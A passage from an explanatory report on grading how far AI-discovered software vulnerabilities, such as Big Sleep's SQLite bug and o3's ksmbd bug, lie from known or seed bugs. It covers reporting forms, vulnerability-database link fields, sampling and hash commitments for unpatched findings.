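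A claim could report each distance separately, because no set of weights for combining them suits everyone. Graders can describe code distance by location and, if the code is similar, by clone type. They can grade root cause with the illustrative rubric or another published one, and should describe the fix they relied on for any grade of 0. For exploitation, they can compare the entry point, conditions, capability and final impact on a named system. The system matters because two flaws can be far apart on some computers and close on others, as the two OpenSSL flaws were.

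Companies have a stake in the grades, so readers need to know who assigned them and what the graders had already seen. Lbath and colleagues, for example, used AI agents to rate the abilities of security tools. Two of the authors first produced 16 ratings themselves and agreed with the agents on 10. They then wrote down their scoring rules, had the agents rate everything again, and reviewed the results, agreeing on 15 of 16. The written rules probably helped, but the authors were now checking the agents' answers instead of producing their own, which can also raise agreement.

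The same team tried a form of blind judging that could work for distances. One agent argued for higher ratings and another for lower ones, without knowing about each other. A third agent judged their proposals in random order with the names removed, accepting 34 and rejecting 30. For a pair of bugs, one person could argue that they are close and another that they are far apart. The judge would see both arguments but not the company's announcement.

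Calculating seed benefit requires the success rates with and without the seed. Counts are better than percentages because 1 success in 5 runs is much weaker evidence than 20 in 100, though both are 20%. The last field, spread, is included because companies choose which discoveries to describe.

### The form for SQLite and ksmbd

Public accounts of Big Sleep's SQLite bug and o3's ksmbd bug are detailed enough to fill in much of the form. An empty cell means the value is unknown.

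| Field | Big Sleep, SQLite | o3, ksmbd |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A commit's message and changed lines; an instruction to look for related problems; the current code; a way to run tests | About 12,000 lines of code; an overview of ksmbd; an instruction to look for use-after-free bugs; a warning against false alarms |
| Designated seed | A commit that changed how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables | None |
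| Nearest known bug | | The login bug |
| Known set | | One bug, which Heelan had found by hand |
| Search effort | | |
| Code | Same project, different module; not clones | Same file, different functions |
| Root cause | No grade, because nobody identified a flaw in the seed | 2, with 3 as the alternative |
| Exploitation | No grade, for the same reason | Logging off instead of logging in; needs a second connection to the same session; both bugs use the freed user object |
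| Graders | One reading of the public accounts, not blind | One reading of the public accounts, not blind |
| Agreement | | |
| Runs with the seed | At least one success, total unknown | Not applicable |
| Runs without the seed | | At least one success in 100 |
| Spread | | |

The SQLite distances are measured from the seed and the ksmbd distances from the nearest known bug, so the two columns can't be compared directly, even though both bugs are AI discoveries in well-known C programs.

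Google could presumably report the number of SQLite runs from its own records, but somebody would have to search SQLite's past fixes to identify the nearest known bug.

For ksmbd, the most useful addition would be a set of runs whose prompt describes the login bug. Comparing those with Heelan's 100 runs would measure the seed benefit. The new runs would need a model whose training ended before May 2025, when Heelan described both bugs publicly.

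The spread is unknown in both cases, but outsiders could do much of the measurement for Big Sleep. According to Lbath and colleagues, Google's public tracker listed 87 of the agent's reports by the end of October 2026, and developers had fixed 82 of them. Graders could compare the fixed bugs with earlier ones where the fixes are public, but only Google can disclose which seeds the agent received.

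### The NIST-led framework

Lbath and colleagues, a team led from NIST, have built the most thorough framework so far for comparing claims about AI and vulnerabilities. They rate four tasks separately: discovering a vulnerability, confirming it, patching it and checking the patch. Each claim receives a place on four scales:

| Scale | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, A0 to A5 | The system contributes nothing | The system chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |
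| Correctness, C0 to C3 | Most results are wrong | Results are as reliable as an expert's, in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |
| Access, T1 to T4 | Only the developer can use the system | Anyone can download the model |
| Evidence, E1 to E3 | The developer's own report | Independent confirmation |

The framework has no scale for distance and no rule for a searcher that starts from a past bug. It defines discovery as finding real vulnerabilities "without being pointed to a candidate". A candidate is a suspected flaw that still needs confirming, so an already fixed bug probably isn't one, and a search from a seed would then count as discovery. The seed might affect the autonomy rating, because a system gets only an A3 if a human prepares each target, and an A4 requires it to work on a given target without human help. Choosing a seed could count as preparation, but the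 framework doesn't settle this. Lbath and colleagues cite Big Sleep as one of the first agents to reach A3 but don't mention its seed commit.

The top correctness rating comes closest to measuring originality, but it concerns how thoroughly people had examined the code. Experts had plausibly examined FreeBSD's network code for years, and the flaw there was still almost a copy of the one in MIT Kerberos. An agent that found only such copies and an agent that found only unfamiliar mistakes could both earn an A4 and a C3. The framework is meant to rate how much of the work a system can do and how often its results are right, so readers can't infer distance from the ratings.

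The team's advice to people who search with AI supports part of the form. They recommend publishing how many targets and reports each result comes from, which is the minimum needed to judge the spread. They also want vulnerability records to name the tool that found the vulnerability. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of new CVE records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder.

### Fields for related vulnerabilities

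Public vulnerability records would be a natural place for the nearest known bug. The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which many databases use to exchange records, already has three fields for links between vulnerabilities. Chang and Cox (2026), in *Open Source Vulnerability format*, define them as follows:

- "Aliases" are other identifiers for the same vulnerability. One patch must fix both entries and nothing else, which is a strict version of the fix test.
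- "Upstream" links a record to the original vulnerabilities it covers, such as when a Linux distribution issues its own notice about a flaw in a library.
- "Related" covers close relatives, including "a similar but completely different vulnerability".

Links in the "related" field are symmetric but not transitive. If A is related to B and B is related to C, A isn't necessarily related to C, which fits the earlier warning about chains of bugs.

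The "related" field is a list of identifiers, so it can't show how closely two vulnerabilities are related or why. *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) explains that the field links vulnerabilities with a common root cause or impact. Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail would qualify because of their impact, and the FreeBSD and Kerberos flaws because of their cause, but both links would look the same. OSV's quality guidelines also call for related identifiers when one record combines several vulnerabilities from another database, and those links reflect bookkeeping more than similarity.

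Databases don't always agree on the links either. Go's *data/reports* notes that OSV's website treats some pairs of records as aliases that the Go vulnerability database's maintainers consider only related. The maintainers sorted the pairs as well as they could. They and OSV disagree about whether two records are at distance zero, which should be the easiest grade to assign.

People also don't always use the field. The record for the logoff bug, OSV's *ksmbd* (2025), lists no related vulnerabilities, although it links to the post in which Heelan compares the bug with the login bug. A reader can find the connection by following the link, but a program that collects related bugs from the field would miss it.

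CVE records have even less structure for this purpose. The CVE Program's format documentation lists fields for the affected files and functions, the weakness class and any tool that helped find the bug, but none for the seed or a related vulnerability. The closest thing is the web link label "related", which marks a page about a related but different vulnerability. It appears in a copy of an older version of the format in Esler's *Merge ~eslerm/ubuntu-cve-tracker*.

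In *Vulnerability relationships in CNA and ADP containers*, Jacobs (2026) proposed a dedicated field for these links. Each link would have a type, such as "sameAs", "distinctFrom" or "possiblyRelatedTo", and the date somebody asserted it. It could also include a short reason and references to evidence. Jacobs argued that a wrong link is harder to correct if nobody recorded why it was made, and rejected a numerical confidence score in favor of the "possibly" types.

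The draft's "relatedTo" type is as broad as OSV's field, covering a shared root cause, a shared family of components or a joint announcement. But the reason can be up to 1,024 characters long, enough for three grades and a sentence about the known set. GCVE (2026), a decentralized project for identifying vulnerabilities, has a similar field with types such as "subset" and "overlap". It lets people add more types, so somebody could add "found from" for a designated seed without waiting for a new format.

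These fields would work well for linking a found bug to its seed or nearest known bug, but not for recording the prompt, the success rates and the spread, which describe a search or a whole project instead of one vulnerability. Companies could publish that information in a system card or on a dashboard and link to it from the record.

### Grading a sample

Grading every finding by hand would be impractical. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities by November 2026. If two people each spent an hour on every bug, the grading would take more than 10,000 person-hours, not counting the search for the nearest known bugs.

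A random sample of 100 bugs would take 200 hours to grade at the same rate. If 30 of them had a root-cause grade of 0 or 1, the share among all findings would probably be between 21% and 39%. With the same percentage in a sample of 400, the range would narrow to about 26% to 34%. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so a company with 50,000 findings wouldn't need to grade many more bugs than a company with far fewer findings.

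A simple random sample might contain too few bugs from small projects. Graders can avoid this by grouping the findings and sampling from each group, as Lbath and colleagues did when they chose 1,417 of the Zero Day Initiative's 14,738 advisories by quarter of release. Grouping AI discoveries by software project would make sense, because a few projects account for many of the bugs.

The sample has to come from all the findings, not just those that developers have patched. Lbath and colleagues' figures for Anthropic show how misleading the patched ones could be:

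| How the report reached maintainers | Disclosed | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| After review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 |
| Directly | 3,216 | 165 |

The reviewed reports make up 37% of the disclosures but 74% of the patched bugs. If reviewers tend to pick bugs of a certain kind, a sample of patched bugs would contain too many of that kind.

### Bugs that developers haven't fixed

Publishing a grade can be dangerous while the bug is unpatched, because an attacker who reads "1, same file" next to the name of the seed knows what mistake to look for and where. Companies therefore can't publish the form for most of their findings right away.

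A company can instead publish a commitment, as Carlini and colleagues did for the details of several unpatched bugs. The company keeps a document private but publishes the document's cryptographic hash. Nobody can work backward from the hash to a long, unpredictable text, but when the company later releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the bug.

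The same method would work for the form. On the day of the discovery, the company would publish a hash of the prompt, the log, the seed and the details of the bug, and independent graders would add the distances once the details were public. This would prevent the company from swapping the real seed for a more distant one after seeing how people reacted. The hashed document should include a long random number, especially if the rest of the document is short. If a company hashed only a grade from 0 to 4, anyone could hash all five possible grades and see which one matched.

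Commitments also help with sampling. If a company published one hash for every finding, an outsider could choose at random which findings to grade, and the company couldn't quietly drop an embarrassing bug from the list. A dated hash would also help establish what was known when a bug was discovered, which is becoming harder as searchers find the same bugs. Lbath and colleagues mention a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

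A matching hash shows only that the document hasn't changed. The company could still have left out part of the prompt or recorded the wrong seed, but there would be a fixed text to check its statements against.

### Choosing a distant seed

If people came to admire large distances, companies would have a reason to start from unrelated seeds. A team could give its agent a flaw in an audio player, let it search an image program for a day, and truthfully announce that the resulting bug was very far from the seed, though the claim would mean very little.

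Requiring the nearest known bug removes most of the benefit of choosing an irrelevant seed. The distance from the audio flaw would still be large, but the form would also have to include the similar bug that developers fixed in the image program last year. The success rates help too, because an irrelevant seed should barely change how often the agent finds the bug.

Someone reporting a discovery could still search carelessly for known bugs and say that none came close. The best protection is to let other people correct the entry, with a date and a reason, as Jacobs's proposal would allow. The form for the FreeBSD flaw might have first listed no nearest known bug, and anyone who remembered the Kerberos advisory could then have added it.

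### Severity and distance

Many people who run computer systems will think this effort is misplaced, because they need to know how much harm a bug can do and whether a fix is available. An exact copy of an old flaw can be just as harmful as an original one. They are right that warnings and patches should come before grading the distance, and the form can be filled in after the emergency.

Severity is much less useful for judging what an AI system contributed. Lbath and colleagues found that, throughout 2026, records naming an AI system as the finder were about as likely to be rated high or critical as other records from the same organizations. Severity alone would therefore show little difference between the two groups, even if one consisted mostly of close variants and the other did not.

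Distance also bears on how much work defenders have left. Some practitioners expect the current surge of discoveries to end once AI systems have searched the existing code, though Lbath and colleagues see no sign of this yet in the software whose bugs they could date. If most new bugs repeat known mistakes, maintainers could find many of the remaining bugs by searching for the same patterns with fairly cheap tools, but old fixes will help much less if most new bugs are unrelated to anything known.
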